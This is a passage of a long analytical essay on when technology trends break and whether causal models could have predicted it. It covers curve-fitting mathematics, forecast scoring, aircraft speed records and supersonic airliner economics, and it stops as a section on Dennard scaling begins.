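# When technology trends broke, and whether causal models would have predicted it

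## What counts as a trend break, and how to score a forecast of one

Many measures of technology have grown at a steady rate for decades and then slowed sharply or stopped. Aircraft speed did this in the 1970s, and processor clock speed did it around 2004. An analyst can forecast such a quantity by fitting a line to its past values and extending it. An engineer can instead look at what has been producing the growth and work out how long that can continue. For much of a trend's life, the two methods may give about the same answer. They differ shortly before a break, when the line still predicts another decade of growth but the engineer knows of a part that will soon stop improving.

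The engineer was right in this case, but engineers have also predicted limits that never arrived, and in those cases extrapolating the trend was more accurate. So the question is whether models of the underlying causes would have predicted the breaks that happened, and how many breaks they would have predicted that didn't happen. Answering it requires a fixed scoring method, and some mathematics to show why the curve itself gives so little warning of a break.

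### Two ways to forecast

Trend extrapolation, or curve fitting, extends a curve fitted to past values of a quantity without modelling what causes the growth. A mechanism-based forecast, or causal model, starts from stated causes of the trend and the limits on those causes. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods, draws much the same distinction. The council says extrapolation assumes that the future is a logical extension of the past, and that it gets harder to do well if the forces behind the trend change substantially. It compares causal modelling to writing and solving equations for a physical system. The weakness of causal modelling is that nobody has a theory of social and economic change to put into the equations.

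Whether a forecast is extrapolation or mechanism-based depends on the reasoning behind it, not the shape of the curve. Fitting an S-shaped curve to past data is extrapolation even though the curve predicts a ceiling, and the council classifies S-curve methods that way. An engineer who expects a trend to continue for ten years because it won't reach a limit in that time is making a mechanism-based forecast, even though extending a straight line gives the same prediction.

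A trend usually has several limits that would each stop it eventually, and the binding constraint is the one that stops it first. A forecaster can be right that a limit exists and still be wrong about the trend, because another limit stops it earlier.

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate, upward or downward, that is larger than the usual scatter would explain. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and single measurements usually land within 20% of the fitted line. One reading 15% below the line is not a break. Neither is a factory fire that sets the industry back a year, if growth then resumes at the old rate, because the fire lowers the line without changing its slope. Each forecast should be scored on the quantity the forecaster named. The clock speed of processors can stall while the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, so two forecasters who seem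 to disagree may both be right.

### Why the early curve gives little warning

An exponential grows by the same percentage every year. A logistic curve, or sigmoid, starts out the same way and then flattens towards a ceiling. Write K for the ceiling, r for the starting growth rate and t₀ for the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Then the logistic and its matching exponential are

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

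E(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀))

and dividing the first by the second gives

L / E = 1 − L / K.

A logistic curve lies below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the gap is 10%, which ordinary scatter in the data hides. At 50%, the exponential is too high by a factor of two, and at 90%, by a factor of ten. If the quantity doubles every two years at first, it takes a little over six years to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, and the same again to reach 90%.

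A real analyst is worse off than this, because they don't know r and have to estimate it. If they fit an exponential to data from a true logistic, the fitted growth rate will be lower than the logistic's starting rate. An exponential that grows at seven tenths of that starting rate stays within 8% of the logistic from 12% of the ceiling to the halfway point. With a handful of noisy measurements from that stretch, an analyst could reach the midpoint, where the growth rate has already fallen to half its starting value, and still find that an exponential fits reasonably well.

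Fitting a logistic instead does not help much. The ceiling can be estimated only from how far growth has slowed, since the growth rate is r(1 − L/K), where r is the starting rate, L is the current level and K is the ceiling. If the starting rate was 35% a year and the level is now 10 units, a measured growth rate of 31.5% implies a ceiling of 100. A measurement of 28% implies a ceiling of 50, and 35% implies no ceiling. An error of about a tenth in the measured growth rate can therefore halve the estimated ceiling or remove it.

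Experiments with artificial data give similar results. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook generated points from a logistic curve and had a program fit them. When the points stopped at the midpoint, the program failed to converge. When they extended two time units past the midpoint, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and one more unit narrowed the range to 0.90 to 1.18. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle parts of the curve.

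Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, are more encouraging. They ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data and found, as a rule of thumb, that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. But the slowdown is well under way by the time the data cover half the curve. The simulated data also came from real logistic curves, and we can't assume that a technology follows one.

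S-curve fits are also biased, according to Modis (2007). *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, which draws on 15,000 to 20,000 fits to historical data, warns that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Even after Modis corrected for this by hand, one forecast, of the number of American Nobel laureates, proved 18% too low ten years later. (Modis replied that this was within the expected error.) If the warning holds generally, people who fit S-curves to a growing trend will tend to predict plateaus too soon. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects predicted plateaus that did not happen, including one from a sigmoid fit to AI data and several from United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off. Alexander accepts that every exponential bends eventually, but objects to assuming that it bends at the moment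 someone analyses it.

Logistic forecasts work when the forecaster knows the ceiling independently of the data. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a projection of how fast the Omicron variant of the coronavirus would displace the Delta variant. The ceiling was known because a variant's share of cases cannot pass 100%. The one important unknown was the difference between the two variants' growth rates, which is the slope of a straight line when the shares are plotted on a logistic scale. The projection got the timescale of Omicron's takeover right, even though Omicron made up less than 2% of cases at the time. For most technologies, nobody knows the ceiling this precisely, and a causal model is an attempt to estimate it.

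### Splitting a trend into its parts

Limits often act on one component of a technology, while people plot the trend for the whole. If a quantity Q is the product of two factors A and B, then ln Q = ln A + ln B, so the logarithmic growth rate of Q is the sum of the logarithmic growth rates of A and B.

A hypothetical printing press's output in pages per hour is the sheets it prints per hour times the pages on each sheet. Engineers raise sheets per hour by 20% a year and pages per sheet by 15%, so output grows by 38% a year (1.20 × 1.15 = 1.38). An analyst who records only the output sees steady exponential growth. The engineers also know that a sheet now holds 16 pages and can legibly fit at most 64, so at 15% a year it will be full in about ten years. After that, only sheets per hour improve, and output growth drops from 38% to 20% a year. Ten years after the break, the analyst's extended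 line is about four times too high.

In this example the output data contain no hint of the break, because growth stays at 38% until the day the sheet is full, whereas growth on a logistic curve slows gradually. More data or a better method of curve fitting would not have helped the analyst.

The engineer can also be wrong. Somebody may invent a finer typeface, which moves the limit. The motors may start to overheat in year five, so a different constraint binds first. Or the manufacturer, having lost one source of growth, may put all its effort into the other and raise sheets per hour by 38% a year, in which case the total never breaks.

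That last possibility is behind a common objection to mechanism-based forecasts, which is that a list of causes tends to leave out the ones that would keep the trend going. Forecasters can see the obstacles, but often nobody has invented the ways around them yet. Many long exponentials look on closer inspection like a stack of S-curves, with each technique taking over as the last one levels off. The objection seems right, but the next technique isn't guaranteed to arrive on time, and only the historical cases can show how often it did.

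### Scoring a forecast

A forecast about a trend break has four possible outcomes.

| | A break came | No break came |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster predicted a break | Break caught | False alarm |
| The forecaster predicted continuation | Break missed | Continuation correctly predicted |

A false alarm is a predicted break that did not happen at the predicted time. If an engineer predicts a limit in 1990 and growth continues until 2004, the forecast is a false alarm, even though growth eventually reached a limit. The claim that a trend "must end some day" gets no score, because no outcome could contradict it.

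The share of forecasts that came true is a bad measure when the event is rare. The standard example is from the 1880s, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in particular regions. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives the tally: 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley claimed to be 96.6% correct, but a critic soon pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley did have skill, since he predicted 55% of the tornadoes, while the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about 4%.

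Trend breaks are rare in the same way. A forecaster who always extends the line will be right in almost every year but miss every break. Judging a method therefore takes at least two numbers: the hit rate, which is the fraction of actual breaks it caught, and a measure of false alarms. Stephenson distinguishes two such measures. The false alarm rate divides false alarms by all the occasions when nothing happened, which for Finley's forecasts is 72 out of 2,752, or under 3%. The false alarm ratio divides them by all the alarms, which is 72 out of 100. Only the ratio is usable for technology, since nobody can count the occasions on which a trend might have broken and didn't. Even the ratio depends on which old predictions survive in print, and it is hard to say whether that makes it too high or too low.

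How many false alarms are tolerable depends on who uses the forecast. The army stopped Finley's tornado forecasts in 1887 because it believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. A firm deciding whether to spend billions on a factory might accept three false alarms for one real warning. The National Research Council argues that the best test of a forecast is whether it led to better decisions. That test is reasonable for a decision maker, but it doesn't show which method can predict breaks.

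A forecasting method also needs a baseline to be compared with. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's law as the default for trends that nobody understands. The law says to expect a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its simplest form, it gives a trend that has run for T years a chance of s / (T + s) of breaking within the next s years. For a 20-year-old trend, that is 20% within five years and 50% within 20 years. The rule is crude, because it depends on when one dates the start of the trend and assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. Even so, a causal model must predict breaks better than this rule to add anything.

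A forecast that did catch a break should also be checked for its direction, date, cause and level. In the printing press example, the engineer predicted a slowdown (direction) in ten years (date) because the sheet fills up (cause), with growth of 20% a year afterwards (level). It makes sense to allow a larger error in the date the further ahead the forecaster was looking. Being two years off is good for a forecast made ten years ahead but poor for one made three years ahead. The cause matters because people can be right by luck. If output slows in year ten because the motors overheat, the engineer got the date right using a wrong model of the press, so there is little reason to trust that model next time.

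### Why the forecast has to come first

Only forecasts published before the break count, because afterward almost anyone can name the cause, and it will seem to have been obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some groups were first told which outcome had happened, though for most of these groups the information was false. In all 24 comparisons, being told of an outcome made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. For example, the estimated chance of a British victory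 was 34% among students who weren't told an outcome and 57% among those told that the British had won.

The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected how they weighed the evidence. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that the officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than did those who believed the Gurkas had won. Similarly, once a technology trend has broken, readers of old technical papers can notice the one article that warned of the true cause and overlook a dozen that warned of something else. Students in a second experiment were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

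These experiments have a mixed record of replication. FORRT's atlas, an open-science project that tracks replication attempts, lists one success for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Given the size of the wider literature, the bias is very likely real, but its strength may vary a lot with the setting. Checking publication dates takes little effort and is worthwhile even if the bias is weak.

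Few forecasts have a clear date and a stated cause, so researchers often use hindcasts instead, in which they apply a method only to data up to some past date and score its predictions against what followed. This works fairly well for a mechanical rule, such as "extend the last ten years". It is less convincing for a causal model, because whoever builds the model today already knows which causes turned out to matter and can hardly avoid including them.

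## Aircraft speed, 1903 to the 1970s

Aircraft got faster for about sixty years and then stopped. "Aircraft speed" can mean the speed record, held by a few military and experimental aircraft, or the cruising speed of airliners, which determines how long passengers spend in the air. The two stopped rising in different years and at very different speeds, so a forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

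### The record and the airliner

The record below covers crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, which burn fuel with oxygen from the atmosphere. It excludes rocket planes such as the X-15, which reached 7,274 km/h in 1967.

| Year | Record (km/h) | Aircraft | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 41 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston |
| 1913 | 204 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston |
| 1923 | 429 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston |
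| 1934 | 709 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | Piston |
| 1939 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston |
| 1945 | 976 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet |
| 1956 | 1,822 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet |
| 1962 | 2,681 | Mikoyan-Gurevich Ye-166 | Turbojet |
| 1965 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet working partly as a ramjet |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet working partly as a ramjet |

The Wright brothers' first flight, in December 1903, flew into a gusty wind at a ground speed of only 11 km/h. Between 1906 and 1965 the airspeed record rose eightyfold, doubling about every nine years. Growth was fastest before the First World War, and after 1913 a doubling took 12 to 14 years. The record rose by only 6% between 1965 and 1976 and has not risen since. If it had kept growing at its average rate for 1906 to 1965, it would have reached about 7,700 km/h in 1976 and passed orbital speed, 28,000 km/h,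 in the early 1990s.

The last row makes the break look later than it was. The SR-71 first flew in December 1964 and was a close relative of the YF-12A, so engineers could already build an aircraft as fast as the 1976 record holder a decade earlier. A forecast of the record made in 1970 would probably have come after the trend broke.

Airliners had a shorter climb. The speeds in this table are approximate.

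| Entered service | Airliner | Cruising speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 300 |
| 1947 | Douglas DC-6 | 500 |
| 1952 | De Havilland Comet | 740 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 900 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 900 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,150 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 900 |

Cruising speed tripled between the DC-3 and the 707, doubling about every 14 years. An analyst who extended that line from 1958 would have predicted 2,200 km/h for 1976, which is almost exactly what Concorde did. So the line was right about the aircraft that manufacturers could build, and wrong about the ones airlines would buy. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service. The Soviet Tu-144, the other supersonic airliner of the 1970s, made 55 passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978. Everyone else has flown at about the speed of a 707 for nearly seventy years. (Such stalls are common, and AI Impacts'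 *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 18 plateaus in eleven series.)

### Each engine had its own ceiling

The record kept rising because engineers switched to new types of engine. A propeller's tips move through the air faster than the aircraft does, because they rotate as well as move forward. Somewhere above an aircraft speed of 700 km/h, the tips go supersonic, the drag on them rises sharply, and most of any extra engine power is wasted. Piston aircraft have gained very little speed since they reached that point. In 2017 the fastest of them flew at 855 km/h in a straight line, 13% above the 1939 record.

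A turbojet has no propeller. It compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and gets thrust from the exhaust, while a turbine in the exhaust drives the compressor. The trouble at high speed is heat. Air that the aircraft brings to rest, at the nose or in the engine intake, warms up according to

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, about 217 kelvin at cruising height, and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At Mach 2 the formula gives 117°C, at Mach 3.2 about 390°C, and at Mach 6 about 1,500°C. Turbine blades can stand only so much heat. The hotter the air is when it arrives, the less fuel the engine can burn in it before the blades fail, and thrust falls away.

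A ramjet avoids this by having no compressor or turbine. At high enough speed, the intake alone compresses the air enough. A ramjet can't start from rest, so the aircraft needs something else to get it moving. The French Nord Griffon, which flew at 2,320 km/h in 1959, had a turbojet inside a ramjet. The SR-71's engine was a turbojet with ducts that carried air around its core to the afterburner, so it behaved partly like a ramjet at top speed.

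The speed record is therefore a series of S-curves, one for each kind of engine. In 1939, an engineer who understood propellers but had not heard of the jet could have used sound physics to predict a plateau at around 800 km/h, and would have been proved wrong by 1945. Extrapolating the curve would have given a much better forecast. In 1965, the same physical reasoning about a turbojet at its temperature limit would have been right. Nothing in the curve distinguishes the two years. The difference is that in 1939 several governments were about to spend heavily on the next engine.

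### Extending the curve

*The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes a remark by the novelist Charles Stross that around 1950 everyone expected the future to bring faster transport. In the best-known example, popular books say that in 1953 US Air Force analysts plotted the speeds of vehicles and found that the curve reached orbit within about four years and the Moon not long after. The story seems to survive only in such retellings, so it's hard to know what the original chart showed. If the story is accurate, the forecast was very good, since Sputnik flew in 1957 and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. But it succeeded because rockets took over from aircraft, and for aircraft alone the same curve failed within about fifteen years.

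*A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (Lenz, 1959), an MIT thesis, was an early attempt to make the practice more systematic. Textbooks often credit Lenz with the idea of using one trend to forecast another that follows it. Combat aircraft had always been faster than transports, and transports had reached the same speeds some years later. Since fighters were flying at Mach 2 by the late 1950s, the method implied that airliners would do so in the 1970s. The forecast was again right about Concorde, but airline fleets as a whole remained subsonic.

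One chart in the forecasting literature of the 1970s fitted a logistic curve to the speeds of US combat aircraft. Its ceiling came from physics: 17,400 mph, the speed at which an aircraft would be in orbit. In miles per hour, with x counting decades from 1920, the curve was

y = 17,400 / (1 + 140e^(−0.652x))

This fits the past well, giving 123 mph for 1920 and 837 mph for 1950. But it gives 4,580 mph for 1980, more than twice the SR-71's record of 2,193 mph, and 9,890 mph for 2000. The ceiling was real, but another constraint stopped aircraft at an eighth of it.

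Robert Ayres, one of the best-known technology forecasters of the 1960s, favoured envelope curves. To draw one, an analyst plots the S-curve of each successive technology and then draws a smooth line touching all of them. An analyst who extends that line is predicting that some new technology will arrive in time to continue the trend, without saying which. This method would have worked in 1939 but failed in 1965. By 1986 Ayres had turned to the nature of technological barriers and how breakthroughs get past them, which is closer to a causal model. Others kept working on the curves. In *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, Murthy and Staib (1984) compared eight models of maximum speed, eight years after the last record was set.

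### How many supersonic airliners?

The forecasts that mattered most at the time were about sales, because governments were deciding whether to spend billions on supersonic transports (SSTs) and wanted to know how many the airlines would buy.

In May 1962, Goodmanson and Romberg of Boeing wrote in *Trends in Commercial Air Transport* that supersonic transports (SSTs) would probably carry most future long-haul traffic. Powers and Power, in *The Supersonic Transport*, a Federal Aviation Administration paper written after April 1967, put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft. They expected Concorde to be in operation before 1970 and said the American SST could be in airline service before the end of 1974. They also expected the government to recover its $1.2 billion once manufacturers had delivered 300 aircraft, and to collect royalties after that.

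Industry forecasts were similar. Forecasts at a 1967 airline conference put the market at 1,250 SSTs between 1972 and 1978, according to a later FlightGlobal account, and the British Aircraft Corporation put its own share at "at least 250". *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business* (2017), a broadcast from January 1967, gives the American industry's figure as about $40 billion in sales. Boeing never built a prototype, because Congress cut off funding in March 1971. The conference forecast was about 90 times the 14 Concordes in airline service.

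These people were not neutral. The FAA ran the American programme, and the manufacturers wanted the contracts. National rivalry also played a part. The head of the FAA had warned that the United States would lose more than 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded, and President Kennedy committed the country to an SST within days of Pan American's taking options on six Concordes in June 1963. A former airline market analyst later complained that speed enthusiasts tended to choose an SST's specifications first and then ask the commercial department to make the figures fit.

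Still, the forecasts had some basis besides self-interest. Another study of the SST and its public acceptance, also titled *The Supersonic Transport*, observes that each generation of passenger aircraft had been faster and larger than the last. Jets had replaced propeller airliners within a few years, and passengers had loved them, so it wasn't unreasonable to expect the same of supersonic airliners.

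### Why flying faster costs more

A physical limit on aircraft speed is one that nobody could pass with known materials and engines, whatever they spent. An economic limit is the point at which flying faster costs more than anyone will pay. The two are related because physics sets much of the cost. But an economic limit can move when prices or laws change, and estimating it requires knowing about the customers as well as the aircraft.

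Air can move out of the way of a slow aircraft because pressure waves travel ahead of it at the speed of sound. Near Mach 1, the aircraft catches up with its own pressure waves. Shock waves form, first over the wing, where the air moves fastest, and then around the whole aircraft. They turn some of the aircraft's energy into heat, and the resulting drag is called wave drag. For a typical swept-wing jet, wave drag starts to climb steeply at around Mach 0.85, so airliners cruise at about that speed. A long, thin shape reduces wave drag but does not eliminate it.

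The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the usual measure of aerodynamic efficiency. In level flight, lift equals weight, so an aircraft with a ratio of 17, roughly that of a Boeing 747, needs thrust equal to one seventeenth of its weight. Concorde's ratio at Mach 2 was a little over 7.

Engines partly make up for this. The overall efficiency of a jet engine, η, is the share of the fuel's energy that ends up pushing the aircraft forward, and it tends to rise with speed. Let m be the aircraft's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the energy in a kilogram of fuel, about 43 million joules. The aircraft needs a thrust of mg/(L/D), so it uses that much energy for each metre it flies. Each kilogram of fuel supplies ηh. Dividing one by the other gives the fuel it burns per metre:

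fuel per metre = mg / (η · h · L/D)

The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Adding up the distance from a starting mass m₀ to a final mass m₁ gives the Breguet range equation:

R = (η · h / g) · (L/D) · ln(m₀/m₁)

Speed affects range only through η and L/D, whose product determines how far an aircraft flies on a given share of fuel. Concorde and an early 747 compare as follows, in round figures for mid-cruise:

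| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.1 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Product of the two | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Mass (tonnes) | 140 | 280 |
| Fuel per kilometre (kg) | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| Seats | 100 | 360 |
| Fuel per seat-kilometre (g) | 110 | 34 |

Concorde burned nearly as much fuel per kilometre as a 747 but carried less than a third as many people, so it used a bit more than three times as much fuel per seat. Drag and engine efficiency account for a factor of 1.8, and mass for another 1.8, since Concorde weighed 1.4 tonnes per seat and the 747 about 0.8.

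That extra weight largely follows from the range equation. To cruise 6,500 km, Concorde has to burn 40% of its starting mass as fuel, against 25% for the 747. Passengers and their bags make up only about 6% of Concorde's take-off weight, so a small design error can take away much of the passenger load. If drag is 5% higher than planned, the additional fuel takes up about 1.5% of the starting mass, or around a quarter of the passenger load.

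Heating also made higher speeds more expensive, but it did not rule them out. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken at the temperatures an aircraft's skin reaches a little above Mach 2, which is why Concorde's designers stopped there. The American SST was to cruise at Mach 2.7, where Powers and Power give a surface temperature of about 500°F (260°C). It therefore needed titanium, which withstands that heat but is expensive and hard to work.

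From Paris to New York, Concorde used about 440 kg (145 US gallons) more fuel per seat than a 747 and saved around four hours. At the 1973 price of about 13 cents a gallon, the extra fuel cost $19, or $5 for each hour saved. The average American worker earned about $4 an hour, so many business travellers would have paid that. At the 1980 price of about 87 cents a gallon, the extra fuel cost over $30 for each hour saved, while average pay had risen only to about $7 an hour. These figures assume full aircraft and count only fuel costs.

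Fuel costs alone can't explain Concorde's failure, because Pan American and TWA gave up their options on it in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis. Size may have mattered more. An airliner earns money by producing seat-kilometres, so an airline cares about speed multiplied by seats. An early 707 with 150 seats produced 135,000 seat-kilometres per hour. Concorde produced 215,000, but the 747 produced 324,000 while flying no faster than the 707. Building larger aircraft was a cheaper way to raise productivity than building faster ones. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, treats aircraft size as a main source of productivity gains and notes that the 747 was roughly four times the size of the last piston airliners.

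The 747 also had high-bypass turbofan engines, which push a lot of air around the engine core and waste less energy in the exhaust. The product of efficiency and lift-to-drag ratio was only about 3.7 for an early 707 with turbojets, not far above Concorde's 2.9. Engineers who compared an SST with the airliners of 1960 therefore got a much more favourable result than those who compared it with the airliners of 1970.

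### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that reach the ground throughout the supersonic part of its flight. People in a strip tens of miles wide hear them as a double bang. Powers and Power explain that speed has surprisingly little effect on the strength of the boom. Height reduces it and weight increases it. The shape of the aircraft also matters, but the quietest design they describe had too much drag to make a good airliner. Reducing the noise this way meant burning more fuel, and a supersonic transport (SST) had none to spare.

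In 1964 the government tested how much people would tolerate sonic booms. The Air Force flew fighters over Oklahoma City about eight times a day, 1,253 flights in all, producing booms of 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot. According to Gizmodo, the tests lasted six months and led to broken windows and thousands of complaints. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. At the White Sands range in New Mexico, repeated booms of 5 pounds per square foot did no damage to buildings in good condition. The problem was therefore annoyance, for which engineers had no formula. Powers and Power thought people would get used to sonic booms, as they had to cars backfiring.

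Officials had been less confident a few years earlier. *Advice and Dissent* (2019), an account of scientists' part in American policy disputes, describes the proposal for the SST under Kennedy. In it, officials expected "scattered public reaction" to sonic booms of 1.5 pounds per square foot, probable reaction at 2, especially at night, and significant reaction at 2.5. The programme's own staff had thus forecast the coming political trouble reasonably well. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

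### Could anyone have called it?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, as part of a wider argument about AI, Scott Alexander uses the aircraft speed record as an example where understanding the process would have been enough to predict when the trend would break. He writes that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h, and that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

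The limit near 3,500 km/h was specific to the SR-71's turbojet core and titanium structure, so the engineering half is wrong as stated. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, reached Mach 4.31 (about 4,600 km/h) in the 1950s, and NASA's X-43A, whose engine burns fuel in supersonic air, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. An engineer in 1965 could have said that the SR-71 would not go much faster, but that a crewed ramjet aircraft probably could, given enough money.

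The economic half holds up better. Air forces had paid for speed because fast bombers were hard to shoot down. By the early 1960s, surface-to-air missiles could reach high-flying aircraft, ballistic missiles could deliver nuclear weapons much faster than any bomber, and satellites were beginning to take photographs. In 1961 Kennedy cancelled plans for a fleet of Mach 3 B-70 bombers. Someone following military budgets had good reason to doubt that a Mach 5 aircraft was coming. But there is no well-known forecast from before 1965 that combined these facts to predict that the record would stall. Under the Lindy rule from the previous section, a 59-year-old trend would have had about a one-in-seven chance of breaking within ten years.

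The best contemporary forecast may be from Cockburn (1968), in *A New Phase in Aviation?*. Robert Cockburn was head of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, Britain's main aviation research centre. He noted that aircraft speeds had doubled every decade for over 50 years, but said that the causes of this growth had changed and that prediction needed a new basis. He saw no imminent demand for hypersonic aircraft, meaning those well beyond Mach 3, and expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay of aviation for many years. Both predictions were right. He used causal reasoning to forecast the break in the trend and identified the correct cause, although the speed record had already gone three years without rising.

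Yet Cockburn also expected supersonic airliners to meet a growing demand on the longer international routes. He argued from the same physics that transport efficiency stays roughly constant above high subsonic speeds, with the best results near Mach 0.8 and Mach 3, because the engines gain about as much efficiency as the airframe loses. This was nearly true in comparison with turbojet airliners, as the figures for the 707 suggest. Goodmanson and Romberg listed economics and the sonic boom among the problems to solve. All of these people knew about wave drag, but they disagreed with the critics, or turned out to be wrong, about costs, competing aircraft and what the public would tolerate.

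Some critics of the supersonic transport (SST) spoke out early, and the engineers and economists among them were right. Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, argued from the early 1960s that the sonic boom would be intolerable and the economics poor. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. In 1969 a panel of White House advisers under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop funding the SST, largely because of its cost and noise. Several leading economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed the subsidy in 1970.

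Singling out Lundberg is selective, because we now know how things turned out. A government official in 1963 would have heard from him along with Boeing, the FAA and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, and most specialists disagreed with him. Many critics were also arguing that SSTs *should not* fly, which is different from forecasting that airlines would not buy them. On airliner speed, I think causal models produced one clearly correct forecast and several expensive wrong ones, all from people who accepted the same aerodynamics.

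Even after the break, forecasts stayed somewhat optimistic. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment correctly expected subsonic aircraft to dominate long-range travel for the rest of the century. But it also described a possible market for 300 to 500 advanced SSTs, restricted to routes over water, and none has been built.

### Supersonic flight in 2026

The American ban on supersonic flight over land removed a large part of the market for supersonic airliners, and fewer sales mean a higher development cost per aircraft. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours deregulation, argued in 2016 that the ban had stopped supersonic aviation. If the ban was the binding constraint, lifting it should bring supersonic airliners back. But it never applied to the open ocean. *Global Demand Model to Estimate Supersonic Commercial Services* notes that Concorde flew the Atlantic for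 27 years. That was probably the best route in the world for it, yet no manufacturer built a successor.

Boeing ran something close to an experiment on this in 2001, when it proposed an airliner called the Sonic Cruiser. The plane would have flown 15 to 20% faster than other airliners but just below the speed of sound, so it would have made no sonic boom and broken no ban on supersonic flight. Some airline executives were keen. According to Airways, Boeing cancelled it in December 2002, blaming fuel costs and the downturn after the September 2001 attacks, and used much of the research in the 787. The 787 flies at the usual speed and burns less fuel.

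The noise rules are now changing. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban and replace it with a noise standard. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft whose long nose is meant to turn the boom into a soft thump, first flew in October 2025. Boom Supersonic, a start-up in Colorado, flew its small XB-1 demonstrator past Mach 1 in January 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. The aircraft stayed under a cut-off speed, slightly above Mach 1, below which the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. Powers and Power had mentioned the same cut-off in the 1960s.

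No supersonic airliner is in service today. Airways gives 2029 as the date for Boom's Overture, which would carry 60 to 80 passengers. If airlines are allowed to fly it over land and still don't want it, cost was what held supersonic airliners back. If they buy hundreds, the ban on overland supersonic flight mattered more than Concorde's record suggests. Even then, Overture's planned cruising speed of Mach 1.7 would make it slower than Concorde, which entered service in 1976.

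## Dennard scaling: the rule of 1974 and its known exception

Computer chips are a better test of causal forecasting than aircraft speed, where the best forecast of the break came after the record had stalled. In 1974 engineers at IBM explained why smaller transistors would be faster without making chips run hotter, and in the same paper they described one effect that would not shrink with the rest. Thirty years later, that effect was a main reason processor clock speeds stopped rising.

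### What a transistor does

A transistor is an electrical switch. The kind used in almost every chip, the MOSFET, has two terminals called the source and the drain, with a short channel of silicon between them. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel, letting current flow from source to drain. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

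In a chip, transistors switch other transistors. To turn the next one on, current has to charge its gate, which acts as a small capacitor. If the gate has capacitance C, the supply voltage is V and the current is I, charging takes about CV/I. Charging and discharging the gate once turns energy CV² into heat, so a transistor that does this f times a second uses power CV²f.

### Shrinking everything at once

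In 1970 IBM wanted a memory chip that would cost about a thousandth as much per bit as the main memory of the day. Dale Critchlow (1999) recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that this required transistors five times smaller than existing ones. Critchlow, who ran the department, and Robert Dennard, who managed a small group in it, decided to shrink a transistor that already worked rather than design a tiny one from scratch. They would keep the electric fields inside it the same so that the smaller version would be just as reliable. Within days, Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen had derived the rule now called Dennard scaling.

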